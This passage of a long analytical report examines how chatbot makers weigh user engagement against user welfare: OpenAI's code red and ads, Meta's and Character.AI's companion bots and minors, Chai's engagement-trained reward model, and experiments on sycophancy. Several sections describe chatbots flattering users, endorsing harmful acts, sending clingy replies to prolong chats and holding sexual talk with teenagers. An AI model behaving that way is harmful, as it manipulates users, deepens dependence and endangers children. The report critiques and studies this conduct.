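On 1 December Altman raised the alarm again in a memo to staff. He declared a "code red", called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and told employees to delay work on other products, including autonomous agents and advertising, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025), which cited unnamed people and a report in The Information. Google's newest Gemini model had just beaten OpenAI's on important benchmarks. The priorities were personalization, speed, reliability and the range of questions ChatGPT could handle, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’*, which drew on the Journal's copy of the memo. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, acknowledged the code red on stage a week later, saying it would force the company to focus and would speed up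 improvement in the models (Fortune, 2025).

Other details come only from the Journal's reporting. According to Tangermann's article *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*, on the technology site Futurism, Altman asked for "better use of user signals" and wrote that OpenAI "should be at the top of things like LM arena". LM Arena is a public leaderboard that scores models by which of two answers visitors prefer. Tangermann concludes that OpenAI was pursuing engagement even if it meant more sycophancy. The quotes don't establish this, since better use of the signals could mean filtering out votes that reward flattery. Still, Altman was setting a goal that measures what users like, seven months after OpenAI had blamed its worst update on training too much on what they liked.

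In the code red, Altman put off advertising so that staff could work on making ChatGPT more popular, which makes it hard to argue that advertising was behind the pressure on usage in 2025. That pressure came from competitors and investors. The delay was short, however, as OpenAI announced its advertising plans on 16 January 2026.

### "Healthy engagement" and the follow-up question

OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". It has adopted some features that might reduce use, such as reminders to take a break during long sessions. It also searches for conversations about suicide and self-harm, and parents can receive an alert if their child appears to be planning self-harm. These measures address crises and very long sessions, but they don't settle how far the company should go in ordinary conversations to make people want to come back.

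At a start-up conference in spring 2025, soon after the failed update, Instagram co-founder Kevin Systrom complained that chatbots follow their answers with a question to draw out another message. He compared this with the way social media companies had pushed up their usage figures. He thought it was deliberately designed to increase daily use and time spent, and he wanted AI companies to focus on giving good answers. ZDNet Korea, citing TechCrunch, reported that he did not name a company.

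OpenAI replied by citing its model specification, which describes how its models should behave. Under it, ChatGPT may ask for clarification when it lacks the information to answer well. When the request is clear enough, it should attempt an answer first and ask for details afterwards if needed.

The rule is sensible, but it mostly concerns a different kind of question from the one Systrom had in mind. If someone asks for a dinner recipe, the specification covers questions that can change the recipe, such as "How many people are you cooking for?" Systrom meant questions like "Would you like a playlist to go with the meal?", which has no bearing on the recipe but makes another message more likely. OpenAI's reply does not settle whether such questions come from design, from training on what users prefer, or from both, and Systrom offered no internal evidence of a design. The nearest thing to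 evidence is the Model Behavior team's complaint that HH was too eager to keep the conversation going, but that concerned one version, which OpenAI withdrew.

### What OpenAI promised about advertising

OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) sets out five principles. Advertising must serve the company's mission by making AI more accessible. Ads will be clearly labeled and will not influence ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI will keep conversations private from advertisers and never sell them users' data. Users will be able to turn off personalization and will always have a way to avoid ads. The last principle, "long-term value", reads: "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." It adds that OpenAI puts user trust and experience ahead of revenue.

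This last promise covers only time spent, whereas the metric in 2025 was return visits, and one can fall while the other rises. After Facebook's 2018 change, time on the platform fell while the number of daily users mostly rose, so Facebook could have made the same promise that year and kept it. A version of ChatGPT that gave shorter answers and brought more people back each day would keep the promise and meet the Code Orange goal.

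OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on 9 February for adults on the free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month. *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the company matches ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and earlier reactions to ads. OpenAI excluded users it believed to be under 18 and kept ads away from subjects such as health, mental health and politics. Free-plan users could decline ads in exchange for fewer messages a day.

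OpenAI's engineers later described how ads are matched to conversations, in a post summarised in Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads*. A model reads the conversation and writes search queries for things the user might want to buy. Someone who asks about a two-day trip to Yosemite and then about a shoe brand's new products might prompt a query for hiking shoes, although the user never connected the two. The system retrieves possible ads, filters and scores them, and holds an auction among the best. It often shows no ad, which the engineers consider normal. Advertisers see only totals such as views, clicks and sales, and OpenAI doesn't plan to show them the queries.

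ChatGPT's advertising service runs separately from the system that writes the answers, so a fault in it can't delay a reply, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). The separation supports the promise that an advertiser can't buy a recommendation inside an answer. It doesn't limit how OpenAI trains the answering model. OpenAI could, for instance, favour versions that hold longer conversations and so create more places for ads.

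### How the advertisements have changed

In March 2026 OpenAI reported that the pilot had not affected its "consumer trust metrics", without explaining what those were. The pilot then expanded quickly. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put ad revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion at the end of August. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported that by 21 October more than 100,000 advertisers had used the service and it was available in 89 countries. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives 83 countries and puts the number of advertisers in late August at 20,000.

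OpenAI also changed its ad formats. On 16 September it began testing Sponsored Agents, which let a user who clicks on an ad talk to a chatbot representing the business. OpenAI labels these conversations and keeps them separate from the user's original chat, according to Resident's *OpenAI Is Turning ChatGPT Ads Into Conversations* (2026). OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) describes a visual format, added in October, that can appear while ChatGPT is generating an image. Schwartz (2026) reports in *OpenAI's ChatGPT Gets Wider Ads, Multi-Image Ads Expands, Expansion & More* that by the end of that month the company had also introduced a wider standard ad and made ads with several images available to all advertisers.

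None of these formats openly breaks a published principle, and in January OpenAI had already mentioned the idea of asking an ad questions. Its new "custom audiences" come closer to breaking one. Shortly before it announced Sponsored Agents, OpenAI began letting advertisers target particular people by supplying their email addresses or phone numbers, according to AdExchanger's *OpenAI Says Sponsored Chats Are The Future*. In February it had promised "guardrails to prevent narrow ads targeting", and a list of individuals is about as narrow as targeting gets. The privacy promise holds, because advertisers supply the list and learn nothing about anyone's chats. But advertisers had complained about the lack of targeting, and within eight months of launch OpenAI had given them more targeting options.

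The sums involved suggest that such requests will continue. OpenAI expects about $2.5 billion in advertising revenue for 2026, and AdExchanger cites a goal of $100 billion by 2030, which an OpenAI executive declined to confirm because the company has filed to go public. That would be a fortyfold increase. Even if the number of users doubled, revenue per user would have to rise twentyfold, through more ads, higher ad prices or more conversations in which to show ads. Higher prices could provide much of the increase without longer conversations, because an advertiser will pay a lot to reach someone who is about to buy a sofa. But OpenAI will probably try all three to achieve a twentyfold rise.

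### Zoë Hitzig's argument

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who had worked for two years on how OpenAI built and priced its models, resigned the day the test began, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). She explained why in a New York Times essay, "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit", which the Indian newspaper DT Next reprinted.

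Hitzig does not object to advertising as such, because AI is expensive to run and ads can pay for access. She argues that advertising built on what users have told ChatGPT about their health, relationships and beliefs could manipulate them in ways that nobody yet has the tools to understand or prevent. Users shared these things partly because they thought they were talking to something with no hidden agenda. She expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's principles but worried about later versions, because the company was building a business with strong incentives to override its own rules.

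Her precedent is Facebook, which promised early users control over their data and a vote on policy changes, then abolished the votes. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, found that Facebook had made private information public through privacy changes it presented as giving users more control. Hitzig writes that this happened gradually, under pressure from an advertising model that rewarded engagement. The leaked documents on ranking also support her point, but her examples are broken public promises about privacy, while the documents concern safety measures that Facebook limited to protect usage and that users never heard of.

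She adds that the erosion may already have begun at OpenAI. She writes that optimising engagement solely to earn more from advertising is against company principles, but that reports indicate OpenAI already optimises for daily active users, "likely" by making the model more flattering. Although Hitzig worked there, she cites press reports for this and doesn't claim to have seen it herself, so her essay should not count as independent confirmation of the story in the Times.

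The timing is a problem for her argument. OpenAI was tracking return rates three years before it showed an ad, and HH won its A/B test ten months before the first ad. A company funded by subscriptions also wants people to come back, so removing the ads would not remove the metric. But advertising does give OpenAI a new reason to want heavy use from people who will never subscribe, and most of ChatGPT's users don't pay. An extra message from a free user, which used to take computing power and earn nothing directly, is now also a chance to show an ad.

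OpenAI's executives respond that user trust helps the business. Benji Shomair, its vice president of monetization, ranks user trust first, user value second and advertiser value last, according to AdExchanger's *In OpenAI’s Ad Business, Advertisers Come Third*. He said that partners sometimes ask for things the company "just can't" do. This is some evidence that the principles restrain decisions, but it comes from the person selling the ads, who previously helped build Meta's advertising business. OpenAI has also changed its position on ads before. In 2024 Altman called combining advertising with AI "uniquely unsettling", according to *OpenAI’s New Business Model* (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

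Hitzig proposes three remedies, which could be combined:

- Businesses that use AI for valuable work would pay a surcharge to fund free or cheap access for everyone else, much as US telecom carriers pay into a fund for rural and low-income customers.
- A board of independent experts and users' representatives would have binding authority over which conversation data advertisers can benefit from, which policy changes count as material, and what the company tells users.
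- A trust or cooperative with a legal duty to users would control their data. Her model is MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative whose members decide case by case whether researchers can use their health records.

The surcharge comes closest to addressing the incentive, because it would pay for free users without making each of their messages worth more. It would probably need a law, as the telecom fund did, since a company that charged it alone would lose business customers to rivals that didn't. The board has a weaker precedent in Meta's Oversight Board, and Hitzig acknowledges that critics have questioned that board's efficacy. Meta must follow its rulings on content moderation, but that doesn't give it a say over the weights in a ranking formula. Hitzig's board would have power over data and disclosure but, as she describes it, none over which version of a model OpenAI releases, so it could not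 have stopped HH. The NYU centre proposes strictly separating staff who optimise ads from staff who align the models, with regular independent audits. This would affect training a little more, but it too is aimed at advertising rather than return rates.

### Engagement in the court filings

On 12 June 2026, New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI for a coalition of 42 states (Harvey, 2026, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*). The subpoena covers advertising, sycophancy and the treatment of minors, and also asks for documents on user engagement and retention (ConsumerAffairs, *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users*).

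Florida sued the same month. According to Benzinga, the state argues that ChatGPT's tendency to affirm users deepens their emotional dependence and encourages them to pay, and that OpenAI benefits from the engagement, the additional training material and a higher valuation. None of these gains depends on advertising, so Florida's theory fits the events of 2025 better than Hitzig's does.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October, mainly accusing it of making unfounded claims about safety (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states treat the sycophancy of some models, and their imitation of human emotion, as evidence that the company was trying to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency. The suits share lawyers and long identical passages, so they effectively make one argument. Their approach resembles the consumer protection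 cases that won $942 million from Meta, according to the Platformer story *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI replied that it has protections for younger users that many other AI products lack, including parental controls and break reminders.

No court has yet established the allegations, as Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) notes. The states can point to ChatGPT's behavior, but to prove that OpenAI made it behave that way for the sake of usage, they will need internal evidence such as the results of the HH test and the memo behind the Code Orange. Haugen supplied such evidence about Facebook. A subpoena or pretrial discovery could bring out the equivalent from OpenAI, unless the company settles first.

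## Companion chatbots at Meta, Character.AI and other firms

People use companion chatbots, which act as a friend, partner or character, mainly for the conversation itself. ChatGPT can do its job by answering a tax form question in one message, but a companion app loses its purpose if people leave that quickly. Limiting how long or how intimately people can talk to it therefore tends to reduce use, at least at first. Meta faced this trade-off in 2024, when Zuckerberg was chief executive, as he had been in 2018, and Clegg ran its policy work.

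### What Meta's safety staff advised

Meta released its companions in early 2024. Senator Edward Markey had asked the company in 2023 to keep minors away from its chatbots, and complained in a 2025 letter that it had disregarded him. Meta's staff objected too. Their messages became public on 26 January 2026 in a lawsuit that New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, brought over harm to children on Facebook and Instagram. Torrez had obtained the messages through legal discovery. *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), a Reuters story carried by DZRH News, quotes several of them.

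In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that he did not think it "advisable or defensible" to offer adults romantic AI characters who were under 18. Antigone Davis, the global safety head, agreed that staff should push to block them. Zuckerberg seems to have accepted this. According to a February message, he thought adults should not have romantic characters under 18 and that at least younger teenagers should not have sexually explicit conversations.

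According to a summary of a meeting on 20 February, Zuckerberg wanted Meta to stress "choice and non-censorship" and to be "less restrictive than proposed". In March, two employees wrote that he had rejected parental controls and that staff were working on romance chatbots open to users under 18. One said that staff had "pushed hard" for a way for parents to turn the chatbots off, but that the AI group's leaders had cited Zuckerberg's decision. Clegg also thought the approach unwise. He worried that sexual conversations could become teenagers' main use of the companions, and asked whether Meta wanted its products to be known for that.

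Andy Stone, the Meta spokesman, replied that the state had cherry-picked documents, and that even these showed Zuckerberg ruling out explicit chatbots for younger users and underage romantic characters for adults. He is right about those two instructions, but he didn't address the parental controls or the romance chatbots for minors. The filing contains nothing Zuckerberg wrote, so its accounts of his views are second-hand. The state also chose which documents to file, as Haugen chose which to disclose, but Meta was a party to the case and could respond with documents of its own.

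The reason recorded in these messages, free choice, resembles Kaplan's objection that civility projects were "paternalistic". The evidence that usage mattered comes from The Wall Street Journal's *Meta’s ‘Digital Companions’ Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025). In a passage copied on Hasnain's personal site, the Journal reports that Meta, pushed by Zuckerberg, loosened its limits on the chatbots "to make them as engaging as possible". TechSpot's summary of the article quotes Zuckerberg telling employees, "I missed out on Snapchat and TikTok, I won't miss on this."

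People familiar with the work told the Journal that companionship, often with romantic undertones, was the chatbots' main use. If so, a ban on romance would have affected much of their use. But the messages Reuters quotes contain no test result or forecast of lost usage. Stepanov's memo about downstream MSI named the metric that a fix must not damage, and nothing as specific has emerged about Meta's chatbots.

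Zuckerberg at first resisted restricting companions to older teenagers, but staff won one limit after long lobbying, and Meta barred registered teen accounts from characters created by other users. Meta AI, its own assistant, stayed open to anyone aged 13 or over. When the Journal tested the chatbots, it found that they would engage in sexual talk with users who said they were teenagers. It also found sexualised underage characters, so Meta had either not built or not enforced the limit on such characters that Zuckerberg reportedly accepted. The company told the newspaper that it had since added controls, according to Axios' *In Meta's AI future, your friends are bots* (2025).

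### The written standards and the pause for teenagers

Four months later, Reuters obtained the rules that Meta's staff and contractors used to judge the chatbots' behaviour in training. Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows* describes the document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which was more than 200 pages long. The rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and to compliment a child's looks, but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

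Stone said these passages were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and that Meta had removed them after Reuters asked about them. He also admitted that the company had enforced its policies inconsistently, and Meta declined to show Reuters the revised standards. It is difficult to see the passages as a simple error, because according to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards. The messages of March 2024 also describe staff building romance chatbots for minors on purpose. In Meta's favour, the document included a warning that its examples were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable" answers, so it set an outer limit rather than a target. But the people training a chatbot had no instruction to mark down an answer inside that limit.

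The report brought pressure from Congress. Hawley (2025), in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, gave the company until 19 September to hand over every draft of the standards and explain who had approved them. In October 2025, Meta previewed controls that would let parents switch off their teenagers' private chats with AI characters. About 19 months earlier, the employees had written that Zuckerberg had rejected such controls.

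On 23 January 2026, Meta went further and said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters worldwide until it had built an updated version for them, according to Reuters' *Meta halts teens’ access to AI characters globally* (2026). The company said it was not abandoning the idea, and *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters* (Diallo, 2026) reports that the new characters would keep to subjects such as education, sport and hobbies. Meta disclosed the suspension quietly, in an update to its October blog post, days before the New Mexico trial opened, according to *Meta halts teen access to AI characters* (Oreskovic, 2026). Meta has not said that the trial prompted the decision, but the timing suggests that outside pressure led to a change that staff had failed to bring about in 2024.

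### The New Mexico judgment

In March 2026 a jury found that Meta had misled young users in New Mexico about safety, and set penalties of $375 million. On 6 August Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that its platforms were also a public nuisance and ordered it to pay another $567 million into a fund to repair the harm. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) also requires Meta to prevent users under 18 in the state from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots, and to prevent adults from simulating such interactions with a minor.

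The judge thought Meta should have expected people to misuse its chatbots. He wrote that the company had argued at length that teenagers work hard to get round its safety tools, yet it expressed "exasperated surprise" that people did not use the chatbots as instructed.

Most of the evidence on engagement concerned Instagram and Facebook. Narayanan, who pieced together the 2018 ranking formula, testified that Meta could measure long-term value to users instead of relying on "very short-term experiments", which he had found to be its common practice. An internal presentation from 2020 linked fewer notifications to fewer sessions and less time spent. But in a later year-long Meta experiment, users who received fewer notifications ended up using Facebook more. Whether fewer notifications reduce use is also a question for companions, because Meta has built chatbots that message users first. Meta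 says these chatbots stop if the user ignores the first follow-up, according to BusinessGhana's *Meta has found another way to keep you engaged*.

Biedscheid found that engagement features harmed teenagers, but he would not order changes to infinite scroll or autoplay. He thought this could put Meta at an unfair disadvantage to its competitors and might conflict with the First Amendment and with Section 230, the law that shields platforms from liability for their users' posts. He did not have these reservations about the chatbots. Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor, had already told Reuters that letting a user post troubling material differs from producing it.

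The order is narrower than Meta's own suspension, since it applies only in New Mexico and only to romantic or sexualised talk. But it covers the Meta AI assistant as well as the characters, and Meta can't end it at will. How well it works depends on how well Meta can tell who is under 18. The judge called age verification the key to safety, but concluded that federal privacy law prevented him from making Meta ask children for personal data.

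Meta said it disagreed with the ruling and would appeal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta ordered by New Mexico judge to pay $567 million* (2026). Torrez expects the appeal to take "months, if not years", according to KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026). The order lasts five years, but that period pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond. Torrez was working with state lawmakers on bills that would cover chatbots, according to Fortune (2026).

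In October 2026 Meta added parental supervision to its Meta AI app. Parents can see which topics their teenager has asked about in the past seven days but cannot read the conversations, Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*. The categories include school, entertainment and health, with mental health as a subtopic, according to Infobae's *Padres y tutores ya pueden ver qué temas consultan sus hijos* (2026). Parents can also choose a stricter setting that limits what the assistant discusses. A parent would learn that a child had asked about mental health, but probably not that the child had come to depend on the chatbot.

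### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat

Character.AI depends on companion chatbots far more than Meta does. Its users create and talk to characters, from video-game heroes to imitations of celebrities, and some pay for a subscription that starts at about $8 a month. Its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, a former Meta vice president, joined in June 2025. Families have sued the company over harm to children, including deaths.

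The company first tried milder measures. Dataconomy (2025) lists filtered characters, restrictions on romantic dialogue, notices telling users how long they had spent on the app, and a tool that gave parents some insight into their children's use. It reports that the number of users under 18 fell noticeably after these measures came in. The safeguards may have caused the drop, but Anand said the share of minors had declined as the app evolved, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. The figures rely on the ages users report, so the drop may also include teenagers who started claiming to be adults.

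On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November and limit them to two hours a day until then. Bloomberg's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) attributes the decision to growing pressure from lawmakers and many lawsuits. In a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025), the company cited news reports and questions from regulators about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly".

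Character.AI conceded more with that phrase than Meta has. Meta's standards, its planned characters for teenagers and the New Mexico order all concern what a chatbot may talk about. Character.AI accepted that long, unstructured conversation, its main product, might be the problem whatever the subject.

Still, the ban affected a small part of Character.AI's audience. The app had about 20 million monthly users, and Anand reports in *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users* that fewer than 10 percent said they were under 18, or fewer than two million people. SiliconANGLE expected them to leave the app, but they could still use its videos, stories and games. The app may have lost a larger share of its chat time than of its users. If minors were 10 percent of users and each chatted twice as long as an adult, they would account for about 18 percent of chat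 time.

No forecast by Character.AI of what it would lose has leaked or emerged in court, so it is unclear who inside the company weighed safety against usage. Anand told the New York Times that the move was "a very bold step" and that he wanted to set an example for the industry. The company also faced several lawsuits, which gave it a strong legal reason to act.

Character.AI then looked for other ways to keep teenagers on the app and introduced "Stories", where they pick characters and make choices as a structured plot unfolds. YPulse's *Character.AI shut down open chats for teens* describes this as an attempt to bring the chats back, and reports that safety advocates were unconvinced. Stories does remove the feature the company had identified as risky, since teenagers choose among options instead of confiding in a character. Character.AI could test whether it also removes the attachment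 by comparing how often teenagers return to the same character in each format.

### Chai's experiment with conversation length

Chai Research, which runs a rival companion app, published an experiment with the explicit goal of making conversations longer. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert, Raina and colleagues, 2023) describes how the researchers trained a reward model to predict which replies would keep users engaged. They used signals from users' behaviour in the app as labels, so they didn't have to pay people to rate answers. For each user message, the chatbot drafted several replies and the system discarded those with low scores, so the underlying language model didn't need to change.

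Selection alone can change a chatbot's character considerably. Suppose that one draft in five is clingy, for instance pleading with the user not to log off, and that the reward model always prefers such a draft because users tend to answer it. With four drafts per message, the chance that at least one is clingy is

1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.59

In this invented example, users would then see a clingy reply 59 percent of the time instead of 20 percent, though nobody at the company had asked for clingy replies. Any reward model that scores replies by whether the conversation continues carries this risk.

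Irvine and colleagues ran A/B tests on groups of 10,000 new daily users, using a model with 6 billion parameters, which was small even then. Their method raised the average length of a conversation by up to 70 percent, which they translate into a rise of more than 30 percent in retention. The rise in retention is relative, so if 10 percent of users had come back before, about 13 percent would have done so afterwards.

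An average doesn't show which users are talking more. If 95 users send 20 messages each and five send 400, the average is 39. That average would rise by 70 percent if the five heavy users went up to about 950 messages and everyone else stayed the same. The gain in retention suggests that Chai's effect was broader than this, but a company that watched only average length could not tell. Whether the increase is concentrated in a few users matters because the study OpenAI ran with MIT found the worst outcomes among the heaviest users. Usage was the objective in Chai's experiment, so no separate safety proposal had to compete with it.

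### Grok and the wish for growth

Elon Musk's xAI makes the chatbot Grok, which had 64 million monthly users when ChatGPT had roughly 700 million a week. The Decoder's *Musk's xAI reports 64 million monthly Grok users, far behind ChatGPT*, citing the New York Times, reports that Musk tried to make Grok "edgier", hoping to drive growth on X, his social network. Grok then produced antisemitic and racist answers, and several senior researchers left. Musk responded by tightening his control and firing managers. As with OpenAI's HH update, a public failure soon followed a personality change meant to attract users, but at xAI the chief executive reportedly wanted the change himself.

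Musk had already promoted "user seconds", a measure of time spent on X. Fortune (2024) criticised his figure because it seemed deliberately vague, and noted that average time on a site rises as casual users leave. Average time would be a poor target for a chatbot too, since it could rise while the product lost everyone except the people most attached to it. The reported aim for Grok was growth on X, which is weaker evidence than a target for minutes of conversation would be.

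## Experiments on chatbots that please their users

Chai's experiment showed that selecting replies can make conversations much longer, but it did not measure whether the longer conversations benefited users. Since 2025, several teams have measured both what users prefer and what serves them. They mostly find a conflict between the two when people ask for advice about their own lives, while a large experiment on economic decisions finds almost none.

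### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11,587 prompts to 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Another language model then judged whether each answer endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

The first 3,027 prompts asked for everyday advice. Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint took the human answers to these from top-voted Reddit replies and professional advice columnists. People endorsed the user's action in 39 percent of the answers that took a side, and the models' rate was 48 percent higher on average. Another 2,000 prompts came from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had ruled against the writer in all of these cases, but the models took the writer's side in 51 percent.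 The remaining prompts described harmful acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document, and the models endorsed 47 percent of them.

The paper's headline figure, that models affirmed users 49 percent more often than people did, seems to be the average of these three results. A relative increase can't be calculated from the zero in the Reddit set, so the figure is probably a gap in percentage points. If so, the models endorsed about 87 percent of the advice-seekers' actions.

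These rates leave out answers that neither endorsed nor criticised the user. A typical model took a side in only 885 of its 3,027 advice answers (29 percent), so the result does not mean that a chatbot tells nearly nine in ten users they are right. A neutral answer can still imply approval, as when someone describes a plan to stop speaking to his brother and the chatbot replies with tips on how to do it. Cheng and colleagues report similar results when they count such implicit approval, and also when they replace the Reddit verdicts with judgments from paid online workers.

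### One conversation about a quarrel

The same team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they recalled a real quarrel and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows the effect of endorsement compared with criticism, in points on a seven-point scale.

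| Measure | Imagined quarrel (804 people) | Imagined quarrel, reply labelled human or AI (801) | Own quarrel, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Intention to come back with similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The live chats are probably the best guide, because participants had a stake in the quarrel. Their willingness to repair the relationship fell by about 10 percent, compared with 28 percent in the first imagined case. The intention to use the chatbot again rose by 13 percent in both cases. Trust in the chatbot also rose, by 6 to 9 percent. When participants wrote to the other person, 75 percent of those the chatbot had criticised apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those whose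 behaviour it had approved.

A neutral, machine-like tone did not change the chatbot's effect on people's judgment. Neither did telling participants that the reply came from an AI, although they trusted it less when they knew. Many described the endorsing chatbot as "objective" or "fair", so they may not have seen its answers as flattery.

The experiments have two weaknesses as evidence of a conflict. First, the comparison chatbot disapproved of the user, and there was no neutral version because participants tended to read neutral answers as approval. Part of the gap in ratings may therefore reflect a dislike of criticism rather than a taste for flattery. Second, nobody had judged who was at fault in the live chats. If a participant's sister had behaved badly, a chatbot that made him less eager to apologise may have served him well.

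### Three weeks with a flattering chatbot

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did include a neutral chatbot for comparison, using a second model to remove validating phrases from its answers. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans used a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations on personal subjects, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, chosen because uncritical support could do harm.

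People usually prefer to take personal problems to friends and family. The flattering chatbot reduced that preference by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale, compared with the neutral one. Its users were also less satisfied with their real social contact, scoring 5.51 against 5.70. That difference would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. These users did not spend less time with other people, and the chatbots made no detectable difference to their intellectual humility. Ibrahim and colleagues preregistered the satisfaction measure as exploratory, so the satisfaction result needs repeating.

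In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles and chose the one they most wanted to keep talking to. The flattering chatbot was chosen by 54.6 percent, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that its advice was the most useful. A test of which chatbot users prefer would favour the flattering one for a reason that has little to do with the quality of its advice.

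The three-week experiment offers limited evidence on whether people stay longer with a chatbot that flatters them. About 16 percent of chatbot users dropped out, with no significant difference between the styles. But participants earned a $10 bonus for finishing, which gave them a reason to return to a chatbot they disliked.

### When users don't want more flattery

The main evidence against a general conflict is *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). Its 1,510 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30 that economists commonly study, such as how to invest savings or how much of $3 to give to a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided at once or first talked to a chatbot for a few minutes. The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, since 62 percent of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. The researchers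 told a second version to help users feel confident in their leaning, which raised the share to 77 percent.

The ordinary chatbot nevertheless brought the choices of people who had first leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together, and it made answers more accurate where a correct one existed. The more sycophantic version had almost none of this moderating effect, but it did not polarise people either. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82 percent had predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push people further apart.

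Users also liked the more sycophantic version slightly less. They rated it 0.07 points less useful on a five-point scale and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, from an average of 65 percent. The second result is only marginally significant, but the choice actually took effect for a random 1 percent of participants. Using GPT-5.2 instead of the older GPT-4o raised willingness to reuse the chatbot by 5.6 percentage points. In this setting, a company would have gained more from a better model than it could lose by making its chatbot less sycophantic.

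The three studies can all be right if users like agreement only up to a point. Cheng and colleagues compared approval with criticism, Ibrahim and colleagues compared approval with neutrality, and Conlon and Schwardmann compared approval with more approval. None of them tested the whole range. The subject probably matters too, since people have more reason to want comfort after a fight with a partner than when choosing an investment. Conlon and Schwardmann say that topics closer to people's identity could give different results. If preference does peak at a moderate level, companies have a commercial reason to stop short of extreme flattery, though perhaps not at the level that serves users best.

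Users can also fail to notice flattery that harms them. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 students to fix faulty machine-learning models with the help of two chatbots. One tended to confirm their mistaken ideas and the other corrected them. The students did significantly worse with the first, yet rated both equally helpful and reliable, and 71 percent said they noticed no difference. With only 24 people, the study could have missed a moderate difference in ratings. But if the pattern is common, a company could not tell from user ratings that its chatbot was making people worse at their work.

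Other users notice the flattery and leave. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) quotes users who stopped discussing emotional matters with chatbots after deciding that the flattery was manipulative. People who write about the problem are unlikely to be typical, but their departures would count against a flattering model in a long enough test.

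### What the OpenAI and MIT studies found

Before most of this work, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had studied well-being more broadly. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), written with MIT, summarises two studies. OpenAI combined an automated analysis of nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions with user surveys. MIT ran a four-week randomised trial with nearly 1,000 people.

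The trial varied whether people used text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and whether they talked about personal subjects, impersonal ones or whatever they liked, so comparisons between these groups can show cause and effect. The engaging voice did not produce worse outcomes than the neutral voice or text. Personal conversations were associated with more loneliness but, at moderate levels of use, less emotional dependence on the chatbot. Impersonal conversations tended to increase dependence, especially among heavy users. These results do not suggest that emotional conversation is simply harmful.

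The researchers did not assign people to heavy or light use, however, so the worse outcomes among the heaviest users are only a correlation. Loneliness may lead people to use ChatGPT more, use may make them lonelier, or both. A company could separate these effects by randomly encouraging some users to take more breaks and surveying everyone a few months later. The trial also did not vary how readily ChatGPT agreed with people, so it can't show that flattery caused any of the harm.

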